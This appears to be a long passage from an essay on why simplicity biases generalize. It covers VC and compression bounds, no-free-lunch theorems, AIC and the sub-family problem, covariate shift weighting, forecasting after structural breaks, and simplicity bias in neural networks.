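The older theorem follows from the calculation for the best of 100 networks. Suppose a family contains 100 classifiers, all chosen in advance, and we have 10,000 training examples. Then, with 95% confidence, every classifier's training error is within 2.0 points of its true error. So whichever one training picks, its training error will be a good guide to its performance on new data. In a larger family, it is more likely that some classifier will look better than it is by chance.

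Most families are infinite, so statisticians replace the number of classifiers with a measure of capacity, which is roughly the family's ability to fit any labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point on a graph, and each classifier in the simplest family draws a straight line and predicts that the mangoes on one side are good. For three mangoes that don't lie in a row, each of the eight possible labellings has a line that produces it. No set of four mangoes allows all sixteen labellings, so the family's capacity is three. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data for every classifier in a family at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the family's capacity is finite.

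The theorem doesn't assume that the truth is simple. It limits only the gap between training error and true error, so a small family may still contain no good classifier. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) therefore describes the justification as relative to the chosen family. Someone who chooses the family of lines has good reason to trust the search for the best line, but needs other knowledge to expect even the best line to be accurate.

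Large networks fall outside the theorem because they can fit random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that the usual explanations of why these networks succeed have three steps. First, training tends to produce some of the functions that fit the data perfectly rather than others. Second, the functions it tends to produce have small weights, are smooth or have short descriptions, and researchers call such functions simple. Third, simple functions generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem for the third step, and they suspect that the word "simple" makes it look safer than it is. They also doubt that anyone could prove such a theorem, because a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Louis, who worked with Mingard on the bias towards short descriptions, also says that there are many versions of Occam's razor.

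### Compression bounds

Wilson thinks that the theorem has existed for decades. In the calculation for the best of 100 networks, each network got an equal share of the allowed chance of failure. The shares can also be unequal. Let P(h) be the share of function h, where the shares of all the functions add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

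where R̂(h) is now the error on n training examples. A function with a large share gets a tight limit and one with a tiny share gets a loose one. The family can be as large as we like.

The shares are called a prior, but they need not be anyone's probabilities that the functions are true. They only have to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Wilson assigns a share of 2^(−K) to a function whose shortest program is K bits long. The shortest program is impossible to compute in general, so in practice researchers compress the trained network and use the file size in place of K, which can only make the limit looser. The table shows how much this adds to the training error for 50,000 examples, at 95% confidence.

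| Size of the file | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.4 points |
| 4,000 bits | 16.7 points |
| 10,000 bits | 26.4 points |
| 166,000 bits | 107 points |
| 53 million bits | about 1,900 points |

The last row gives the size of the small Inception network at 32 bits per weight, without compression. The row above it gives the space needed to list 50,000 random labels in ten classes. A network that has fitted random labels can't be compressed much below that size, because the labels can be recovered from its file and the photographs, and at that size the bound is useless. A network that has fitted the true labels may compress to far less, so the bound can distinguish the two networks, which a count of their weights cannot.

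Early results were weak. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gave the first error limit better than guessing on problems of practical size, but described it as "far from tight". The paper estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet would need to fit into 30 kilobytes for a tight limit, about a tenth of the compressed size it had achieved. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, the formula above gives an error limit of 36% at that size, compared with an actual error of 30%. At ten times the size, the limit is 92%.

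Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found that networks trained on real data compress much further than people had thought. Wilson reports that, for a network with millions of weights, they showed that the error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the formula to a range of good weight settings, which can save bits because no single setting has to be specified exactly. With the simple formula and a prior fixed before training, a limit of 16.6% would require a perfect fit and a file of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. That limit is easier to reach if one uses part of the training data to help choose the prior and only the rest to compute the bound. This is legitimate, but the rest then serves much like a test set.

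A theorem connects the description length of a single function to its accuracy on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues respond in a footnote that the theorem's bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. In their view, this is the kind of assumption about the world that still needs a justification.

That answer is right about simple functions in general, but it understates the bound's value in particular cases. Once a network has been trained and compressed, we don't need to assume that it is compressible, because we can check the size of the compressed file. We do make an assumption when we expect the next network, on the next task, to be compressible too.

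The theorem also gives no special advantage to simple functions. Short descriptions get tight limits because there are few of them. At most 2^10 files have exactly 10 bits, so each can have a fairly large share. We could assign those files to functions that bend wildly, and those functions would then get the tight limits. A loose limit also doesn't imply that a network will perform badly. The uncompressed Inception network has a limit of 1,900 points and is still right 86% of the time.

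### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to all possible tasks with two labels. Averaged over those tasks, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen examples right. Like other no-free-lunch theorems, it might seem to show that no bias can be justified.

Mingard and colleagues' network with seven binary inputs shows why. Its training left 64 of the 128 possible input combinations unseen. For any one of these, half of the functions that fit the training labels output 0 and half output 1, so whatever the network predicts is right for half of those functions. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give another version in their textbook, in which every learning method has a task on which it probably does badly, although some other method would do perfectly.

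These theorems rule out the claim that simple functions predict better on every conceivable task, or on average over all of them. They don't affect the guarantee from a test set. If the Inception network had been given a task picked at random from all possible tasks, it would almost certainly have done no better than guessing on the test photographs, and its test accuracy would have revealed the failure.

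They also don't show that a single bias can't work well on most of the tasks that people care about. Goldblum and colleagues point out that giving every task equal weight amounts to assuming that the labels are almost pure noise. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a bias towards short descriptions can do very well on the few tasks with regular labels while doing only very slightly worse on each of the others. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels, those of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular data sets they tried shrank to well below the size of random labels, so real tasks are clearly not a random draw from all possible ones.

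The simplest function that fits the data isn't necessarily the best predictor on real tasks, because labels can be far from random and still follow a more complex rule than the one the network is biased toward.

### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three reasons why a preference for simple functions might be a good one.

**The world is simple.** The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general principle hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning can't be evidence for a simple world if the simple world is supposed to explain that success. Moreover, even if the laws of physics are simple, the function that determines from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a gull might be very complex, whereas networks are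 biased towards functions that are simple in terms of the pixels.

**The data are made simple.** People decide what to measure, how to sort it and what to leave out, and this may put simple patterns into the data for a network to find. The bird photographs are an extreme case, since Sagawa and colleagues created the link between bird and background themselves. But Sterkenburg and colleagues mention internet text as an obvious difficulty. Language models learn from it very well, although hardly anyone arranges it beyond marking it as text, so preparing the data can be only part of the answer.

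**The assumption holds for particular kinds of data and tasks.** In a 2025 paper, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical properties, such as correlations among many pixels at once and regularities that repeat across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This view fits the experiments best, since the most suitable activation function in Teney and colleagues' search depended on the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Ohad Shamir that if a method can fit noise harmlessly on one learning problem, it cannot do so on certain others.

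The local answer has the drawback of replacing one principle with a separate investigation for each kind of data. The property that matters may also not be simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues aren't sure that Batterman and Woodward would call theirs simplicity. Still, a case-by-case approach is close to Sober's own.

### The sub-family problem

In 1994, Forster and Sober raised another difficulty with moving from a function to a family, as an objection to their own argument. For example, after seeing the coin land heads 55 times in 100 tosses, someone could propose a family with a single member, on which the chance of heads is exactly 0.55.

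| Family | Log-likelihood | Parameters | AIC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance is 0.50 | −69.31 | 0 | −69.31 |
| Chance is adjustable | −68.81 | 1 | −69.81 |
| Chance is 0.55 | −68.81 | 0 | −68.81 |

AIC prefers the new family because it has the best possible fit and no adjustable parameters. But the new family's expected score on 100 new tosses of a fair coin is −69.82, so AIC has chosen a hypothesis that overfits, which it is meant to prevent. The same trick works for curves. One can fit a cubic, which has four parameters, and then put the best-fitting cubic into a family of its own. If this is allowed, AIC always chooses the closest fit, regardless of simplicity.

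Forster and Sober reply that a method of estimation can be right on average even when we know that a particular estimate is wrong. Suppose you weigh something on a kitchen scale and then toss a coin, adding 10 kg for heads and subtracting 10 kg for tails. The result is right on average, but if the scale reads 7 kg and the coin lands heads, you know that 17 kg is too much. Similarly, they argue, when a tiny family lies very close to the data, we know that its AIC score is probably too high.

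Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, think that this reply would also count against successful theories. If a physical theory had named one particular cubic before anyone took a reading, and it then fitted the readings as well as any cubic could, that would be a great success for the theory. Yet its family would be just as small and just as close to the data as the one made up afterwards. They conclude that the difference lies in where the family came from, and that AIC is reliable only if each family was considered for a reason that didn't depend on the current data.

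They tested this on ten million simulated data sets of 100 points each. When they built a one-member family from the best-fitting cubic in each data set, its score was too high by 3.9991 on average, almost exactly the penalty of 4 that it did not receive. They then scored a curve that they had fixed beforehand, close to the true one, using only the data sets in which the best-fitting cubic happened to land near the fixed curve. Its score was too high by just 0.43, so most of its average lead of 3.22 over the family of cubics was real.

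The same rule forbids adding families without limit. Someone who lists every cubic as a separate family before seeing the data, then picks the one that fits best, ends up with the same curve as someone who made up the family afterwards. With 100 networks and one test set, the penalty for the longer list is 0.6 points. With infinitely many cubics and no adjustment for their number, the protection disappears.

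The same problem arises for a trained network, because its function belongs to many families. One family contains every function the architecture can compute, and for the small Inception network it has more than a million parameters. Another contains the functions with weights no larger than the network's, and another contains those that compress to files no longer than its own. The smallest family contains only the function itself. The network counts as extremely complex or as simple as possible depending on which family we choose, and nothing about the network determines that choice.

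Fatollahi and Alishahi's rule settles part of this question by excluding any family defined to fit the already trained network, and any language invented after training so that the network's description is one bit long. Compression bounds satisfy the rule if the coding scheme is fixed in advance. A test on new photographs also satisfies it, because training fixed the function before the test and the test photographs had no part in choosing it. With respect to those photographs, we can treat the function, like the cubic that the theory named beforehand, as a family with one member and no adjustable parameters, so its test score needs no correction.

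However, the test doesn't show which of the larger families is responsible for the network's accuracy. The Inception network's score counts in favor of functions with small weights, functions with short descriptions and functions that convolutional networks tend to learn, all at once. Finding out which of these properties helped requires varying them separately, on more than one task.

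## Which step of the argument fails when deployment data differ, and can it be repaired?

Akaike's theorem and the guarantee from a test set both assume that new data come from the same source as the old data. Forster and Sober call part of this assumption the "uniformity of nature", meaning that the true curve stays the same. But an unchanging curve isn't enough. Suppose you took all the readings from the pot between 20 and 60 degrees, and you now want to predict the pressure at 150 degrees. Even if the relation between temperature and pressure hasn't changed, AIC can select the wrong family, because you never measured temperatures that high.

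### The same curve at a new input

Let the inputs be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and let the noise variance divided by the number of readings be 0.003, as it would be with 100 readings and a noise variance of 0.3. The true curve is a straight line plus two small bends:

truth = line + 0.2 q(x) ± 0.05 c(x)

q(x) = √5 (3x² − 1)/2

c(x) = √7 (5x³ − 3x)/2

The bends q and c are Legendre polynomials, scaled so that their squares average 1 between −1 and 1. Their product averages zero over that range, as does the product of either one with any straight line, so we can add up the squared errors from omitting them. Omitting a bend adds the square of its coefficient to the expected squared error, which comes to 0.04 for the quadratic bend and 0.0025 for the cubic one. Each estimated parameter adds 0.003. The fitted line has two parameters, so its expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.0025 + 2 × 0.003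 = 0.0485, not counting the noise in the new readings.

The sign of the cubic bend can be plus or minus, which gives two possible worlds.

| Family | Error from −1 to 1, either world | Error at x = 2, plus sign | Error at x = 2, minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.0485 | 22.2 | 0.08 |
| Parabola | 0.0115 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| Cubic | 0.0120 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

Between −1 and 1, the parabola is the best choice whether the sign is plus or minus. At x = 2, it is still the best choice if the sign is plus, but if the sign is minus, the line's error is more than sixty times smaller than the parabola's. AIC can't distinguish the two cases because, apart from the straight-line part, one true curve is the mirror image of the other, and each family fits a set of points exactly as well as it fits their mirror image.

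The errors at x = 2 are large because the bends grow quickly outside the range of the data. The cubic bend c is never larger than 2.65 between −1 and 1, but it reaches 45 at x = 2, where q is 12.3. With a plus sign, the line is off by 0.2 × 12.3 + 0.05 × 45, or about 4.7, which gives a squared error of about 22. With a minus sign, the two omitted bends almost cancel, so the line is nearly right at x = 2 by luck.

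The readings do contain some evidence about the sign, because the fitted cubic coefficient has a standard error of 0.055 and so has the right sign about 82% of the time. With more readings, AIC would come to select the cubic, which contains the true curve here. But a smaller bend could then cause the same problem. A fourth-degree bend with a coefficient of 0.01 would add only 0.0001 to the squared error within the range, so it would be worth a parameter only with more than thirty times as many readings, yet at x = 2 it would move the true curve by about 1.7.

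### The error that no longer cancels

Part of each error in the table comes from estimating parameters from noisy readings. This part grows outside the range, but one can still calculate it from the inputs and the form of the family. Within the range, it is 0.003 times the number of parameters, which is 2, 3 or 4. At x = 2, it is 0.003 times 13, 164 or 2,187, respectively.

The rest of the error comes from what the family leaves out. As the example with the slight bend showed, this error cancels when the new readings have the same inputs as the old ones, but it doesn't cancel at x = 2. The old readings show that the line misses the truth by 0.0425 on average, in squared units, but at x = 2 it misses by either 22.2 or 0.04. The argument therefore fails at the step where it uses the fit to old data to measure what the family will miss on new data.

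Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2015), in *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*, trace the failure to the same step. Criteria like AIC work well in practice even when the model family doesn't contain the truth, because the likelihood gives a rough estimate of the error on new data. It no longer does so when the distribution of inputs changes.

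To fix this, they assume only that the largest family under consideration contains the truth, and use that family to estimate what the smaller ones leave out. In the Legendre example, they fit a cubic and measure its distance from the fitted line at x = 2. The average distance is 4.7 with a plus sign and 0.2 with a minus sign, so the method is right on average. But the distance has a standard deviation of 2.6, so a single set of readings will often mislead. The method also fails if the truth has a fourth-degree term, which the cubic leaves out.

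Forster saw similar limits in the argument. By 2000 he distinguished errors of extrapolation from errors of parameter estimation, and he thought that the standard methods of model selection dealt mainly with estimation. In *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002), he wrote that Akaike's explanation of AIC's success is "limited to interpolative predictive accuracy". Interpolation here means prediction within the range of the data, not a perfect fit to them. Forster left open whether simplicity helps with extrapolation for some other reason. If it does, the reason can't be that simple families have a general advantage, since the line is the best of the three at x = 2 in one world and the worst in the other.

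### The wolves of Yellowstone

In the Legendre example, only the inputs change. Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that scientists who forecast complex phenomena can rarely count on the old and new data having the same distribution. Their case study is the return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park, which began in 1995.

According to Boyce (2018), the ecosystem responded to the wolves' recovery in complex and unexpected ways. At first, the main interaction was between wolves and the elk they hunted, but grizzly bears, cougars and bison later became more influential. If bears had little effect on elk in the early years, an ecologist using AIC on data from those years would have left out a term for bears, because it would not have improved the fit enough to outweigh its penalty. Omitting the term would have helped predict more years like the early ones,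 but might have made predictions for the following years worse.

Moll and colleagues call this a practical limitation, because scientists often want to predict the future. They suggest that AIC might still support simplicity by leading to better explanations of complex phenomena. That would be a different justification from Forster and Sober's.

### Giving the old data new weights

If deployment changes only how often different inputs occur, one can correct the estimate by weighting each old example by the density ratio:

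w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Each input's loss is weighted by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), so an input that is three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times. The average weighted loss over the training distribution p_old equals the average unweighted loss over the deployment distribution p_new, because p_old(x) cancels.

In the bird photograph example, suppose that the four combinations of bird and background are as common in the training source as in the training photographs, and that all four will be equally common in deployment.

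| Bird and background | Share in training source | Share in deployment | Weight | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 73.0% | 25% | 0.34 | 99.3% |
| Water bird on water | 22.0% | 25% | 1.13 | 96.3% |
| Land bird on water | 3.8% | 25% | 6.5 | 73.3% |
| Water bird on land | 1.2% | 25% | 21.4 | 72.6% |

Accuracy on held-out photographs from the training source is 97.3% without weights and 85.4% with them. The weighted figure is correct for the deployment mix, and an engineer who knew that mix could have calculated it without any photographs from deployment.

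Weights can also change which member of a family fits best. Suppose the true curve is y = x², the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the new ones will be spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The density ratio is 2 in the upper half of the old range and 0 in the lower half, so weighting discards the readings from the lower half. The best straight line for the whole range is y = x − 0.17, while the best one for the upper half is y = 1.5x − 0.54. On the new inputs, the squared error from leaving out the bend is sixteen times smaller for the second line than for the first.

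But weighting discards half the readings, which doubles the error from estimating the line's parameters. If the noise variance is 0.25, weighting helps only when there are more than about 96 readings. With parabolas instead of lines, weighting never helps, because the best parabola is the same for the whole range and the upper half, so weighting only doubles the estimation error.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) proved general versions of these results. With plenty of data, the density ratio is the best weight if the family doesn't contain the truth, and equal weights are best if it does. With a moderate amount of data, the best choice lies in between. A common compromise is to raise each density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives equal weights and λ = 1 gives the full density ratio. Shimodaira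 chose the weights with a modified version of Akaike's criterion, which estimates the expected loss on the new inputs, correcting for overfitting.

### Weighted cross-validation and singular models

Shimodaira's criterion relies on the kind of mathematics that breaks down for singular models such as neural networks. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, found a method that avoids this problem. It is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, except that one multiplies the loss on each missing example by that example's density ratio before averaging:

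estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ w(xⱼ) × loss on example j after training without it

The proof is short. The missing example has no influence on the model that predicts it, so we can average over its possible values. Its input is drawn from p_old, which cancels the denominator of the weight. This leaves the average loss on new inputs of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof does not depend on the form of the model, the loss function or the training method, and Sugiyama and colleagues point out that it covers multilayer neural networks.

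They tried the method on 150 noisy readings of a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1/2, and the new inputs were centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1/4. They fitted straight lines with values of λ from 0 to 1, chose among them by cross-validation, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The average error on new data was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Using the new data to pick the best λ each time would have given 0.069.

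Weighted cross-validation requires repeated training, which is expensive for a large network. Iba and Yano avoid it by extending WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for singular models. Their criterion needs only one sample of parameter settings, drawn from a posterior distribution that uses the weights w^λ. In words, it is

−average of w × log(mean probability of each example) + average of w^(1+λ) × variance of the example's log-probability

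When every weight is 1, this criterion is WAIC. With full weights, the penalty multiplies each variance by the square of the density ratio, so a photograph of a water bird on land counts about 458 times as much as it would in WAIC. The criterion therefore penalises a model most for flexibility on inputs that are rare in training but common in deployment. In their experiment with a single ReLU unit, choosing λ by this criterion gave errors close to the lowest achievable, and choosing it by WAIC gave larger errors.

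The reasoning behind Akaike's penalty still holds under this kind of shift. Fit to the old data still overstates accuracy, and flexibility must still be penalized, but the size of the overstatement and of the penalty now depends on the deployment data. The penalty is still hard to compute for a large network because the new criterion needs the same demanding sampling as WAIC.

### What the weights require

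*Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023) defines covariate shift with the further condition that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. Weighting relies on this condition and on an unchanged relation between input and output. It also requires the density ratio to be known or estimated.

If the training source had no mismatched birds, as in one of Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, two of the four weights would require dividing by zero, and there would be no held-out photographs to apply them to. The curve at x = 2 has the same problem. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore say that their method handles only "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training examples are few but not absent.

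Estimating the ratio can be easy when there is one input variable. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the densities in their experiment from the training inputs and 100 unlabelled new ones, the errors were only slightly larger. The ratio is much harder to estimate for photographs, because nobody can write down how probable each possible array of pixels is. The weights for the birds were easy to calculate only because the data set's creators had recorded each bird's background.

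Even a known ratio can vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 held-out photographs from the training source. About 12 of them show a water bird on land, and these 12 carry a quarter of the total weight. Weighting then raises the standard error of the accuracy estimate from 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.5 again would take more than 70 times as many photographs.

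Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study the same problem in model fitting, where a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. Instead of choosing one λ, they average the models fitted with several values. As the data increase, their average comes to do as well as the best possible weighted average of those models, provided that the family does not contain the truth. If it does, the method moves towards equal weights, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which case applies.

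Flattening the weights makes the fit steadier, but flattened weights can't be used to estimate accuracy. Taking the square root of each bird weight reduces the largest from 21.4 to 4.6 and raises the estimated accuracy from 85.4% to 93.5%. Shimodaira, Sugiyama and colleagues, and Iba and Yano therefore use flattened weights only to fit the models, and full weights to compare them.

Weighting the training loss also does not help with a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss on every training photograph is close to zero, and so is any weighted average of those losses. The weights are useful only on photographs that the network was not trained on.

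### When the family contains the truth

Shimodaira's result about equal weights suggests that a good enough family might not need repair. Tian (2024) gives a short argument for this in *Lecture 3*. If the family contains the true relation, then for any single input, the true parameters give the outputs a higher expected log-likelihood than any parameters that make different predictions there. The true parameters therefore remain the best ones however often each input occurs.

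Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite amounts of data. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data has an expected excess loss of order

trace(I_new × I_old⁻¹) / n

Here I_old and I_new are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply data from each source would determine the parameters. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the sources are the same, the trace equals k, the number of parameters, as in Akaike's penalty.

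For predictions at x = 2 in the Legendre example, the traces are 13 for the line, 164 for the parabola and 2,187 for the cubic. If the truth were a straight line, all three families would contain it, and their expected errors would be 0.04, 0.49 and 6.56 at x = 2, compared with 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012 between −1 and 1. Extrapolation would then make the case for the simplest family far stronger. But this depends on the truth having no bend at all, and readings between −1 and 1 can never rule out a bend that is too small to see there but large at x = 2.

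Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption suits modern machine learning, because large models can express almost any relation. That is a weak reason to apply the theorem to networks like the small Inception, because a model family that contains the true relation helps only if training finds it. The theorem also requires enough data and a training loss with a single lowest point, which such a network lacks.

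### Changes that unlabelled data can't reveal

All these repairs assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. Engineers often have labelled examples from training and many unlabelled inputs from deployment, but they can't use these data to check the assumption.

To see why, write down the probability of everything the engineer has observed:

product of P_old(x, y) over the old examples × product of P_new(x) over the new inputs

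The new relation, P_new(y | x), doesn't appear in this formula. Two worlds can have the same training source and the same deployment photographs even if the relation stays the same in one and every deployment label is reversed in the other, so that "water bird" now means a land bird. The engineer's data are exactly as probable in both worlds. Any test for a changed relation will therefore report a change equally often in both, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect the reversal only 5% of the time.

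The weighted accuracy estimate for the birds would be 85.4% in both worlds, although the network's real accuracy after the reversal would be 14.6%. Information criteria would also give the same scores in both worlds.

Unlabelled inputs can show that the inputs have changed. This may be a useful warning if an engineer knows from experience that new kinds of input often come with new relations between inputs and labels, but unlabelled inputs can't provide the evidence for that connection. A few labels from deployment would help much more, and ten labelled photographs would almost certainly expose the reversal.

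### Do simpler models forecast better after a break?

Economists have long had to forecast quantities whose behaviour changes. They call a lasting change in the relations between variables a structural break. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* found that breaks were present and mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series it examined, and that no single model was always best.

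In *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, from the mid-1990s, Clements and Hendry explain how a simpler, false model can forecast better than the true one after a break. Suppose an unemployment rate has a long-run level of 4% and moves halfway back to that level each year, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The long-run level then rises to 8%, and unemployment settles around 8% before anyone updates the models. The table gives the expected squared error of three forecasts for the following year, ignoring parameter estimation error.

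| Forecast | Parameters | Error with no break | Error after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway back to 4% | 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Same as this year | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Always 4% | 1 | 1.3 | 17.3 |

The first forecast comes from the model that was true before the break. After the break, it still pulls the prediction towards the old long-run level, so it is too low by 2 points on average. The "same as this year" forecast doesn't use the long-run level, so it can't be wrong about it. It becomes the better forecast once the long-run level moves by more than about 1.2 points.

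"Always 4%" also has fewer parameters than the true model, but it does worst because it keeps the one number that changed. Accuracy after the break therefore depends on which parameter a model leaves out. Clements and Hendry think a large model is more likely to include accidental or irrelevant features that later change, which gives some support to parsimony. But they don't recommend the simpler kind of model in general, since it has a larger error variance when there is no break.

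They also discuss a repair that makes the model more complicated by adding a correction to its forecasts to allow for the break. For the unemployment rate, adding 2 points would remove the bias. Such corrections can remove most of the bias when the break comes before the forecast, but the variance may be much larger. A model chosen for its forecasts may also be useless for other purposes. If it omits how a tax affects spending, it can't predict what a tax cut will do.

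Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, asked when a forecaster should include a variable if a break occurs either just before the forecast or in the first period forecast. Without breaks, the forecaster should keep a variable if its noncentrality is above 1, which roughly means that its true effect is larger than the standard error of the estimate. Akaike's theorem describes the same trade-off. In the Legendre example, the cubic coefficient is 0.91 standard errors, just below the threshold.

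Castle and colleagues found that the rule still applies when there are structural breaks. This is evidence that the trade-off can survive some kinds of shift, but the finding doesn't favour models that are simpler than usual. Castle and colleagues conclude that forecasters should include variables more readily than conventional significance tests allow. AIC already does this, since it includes an irrelevant variable about 16% of the time, compared with 5% for the usual test. However, an irrelevant variable does harm if its mean shifts, because the model then passes the shift on to the forecast.

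Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, show that a model that ignores a break forecasts better if the break is small enough. Suppose you forecast a quantity from its average, using 90 readings from before a break and 10 from after it, with a noise variance of 1. Averaging only the last 10 gives an estimate with a variance of 0.1. Averaging all 100 reduces the variance to 0.01 but adds a bias of nine-tenths of the break. The average of all 100 is the better forecast if the break is smaller than a third of the noise's standard deviation. The simpler model then forecasts better despite being false, for the reason Forster and Sober gave, and the forecaster can estimate whether the break is small enough because 10 of the readings come from after it.

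## Does a simplicity bias help or harm on shifted data?

A forecaster gains by leaving a parameter out of a model only if that parameter is the one that changes. Similarly, a neural network's simplicity bias helps on shifted data if it keeps the network from relying on features that stop being reliable, and hurts if it favours those features.

### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. In one data set, each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separated the classes. Each of the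 other 49 numbers fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four thresholds.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which broke the feature's link with the label. Shuffling the first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 of the others did not change it. The result was the same for several kinds of network and for a data set with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

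The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. If the digits stopped matching the vehicles, all four networks would be guessing at the vehicle. The same bias would protect a digit classifier from a change in the vehicles, and the training data fit both tasks equally well.

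Shah and colleagues also found that a simplicity bias can do harm without any shift. In another experiment, they made the simple feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. They fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples but got only 94% to 95% of new ones right, even after a search for the best training settings.

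Akaike's trade-off would not have favoured the simple feature here. The feature carried no information about the label in about 10% of the examples, and each of those examples lowers the log-likelihood of a rule based on it by at least 0.69. Over 10,000 training examples, the loss is about 690, so AIC would favour a rule that avoided it with up to 690 extra parameters. A rule based on one of the complex features needs only about 60, most of them weights to pick out the feature. So the networks' bias was far stronger than concern for predictive accuracy could justify.

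Two common remedies failed to stop networks from depending on the simplest feature. These were averaging several independently trained networks and adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

These data sets were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody had a general definition of a feature, so researchers built data in which the features were obvious. The paper gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also harm some groups when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

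### Training past the bias

Starting from different random weights doesn't avoid the bias, because the networks end up with much the same solution. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) therefore trained many models together and penalised similarity between their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Two models that both rely on the digit in an image have similar gradients, so the penalty pushes one of them to use something else.

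They tested this on collages of four pictures, each of which predicted the label: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still matched the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
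| Best of 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Best of 32 with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Best of 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The ordinary models all used only the digit. With the penalty, some models learned to use each of the other pictures, though not quite as well as models that had no alternative.

The gains on real images were smaller. In one data set, the training photographs showed each of six activities in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs showed them in another, such as climbing on ice. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. In another data set, the models were trained to recognise objects in three visual styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a fourth. The best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

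It isn't clear that extra complexity caused the first of these gains. Teney and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the gradients, which favours functions that vary slowly and so are simpler in one sense. With this penalty, the best model reached 67.0%, almost the same score. However, when they used the best models from one of the style tests to detect horses and people in a different collection, the similarity penalty raised the score from 74.6 to 79.7, while the gradient penalty slightly lowered it.

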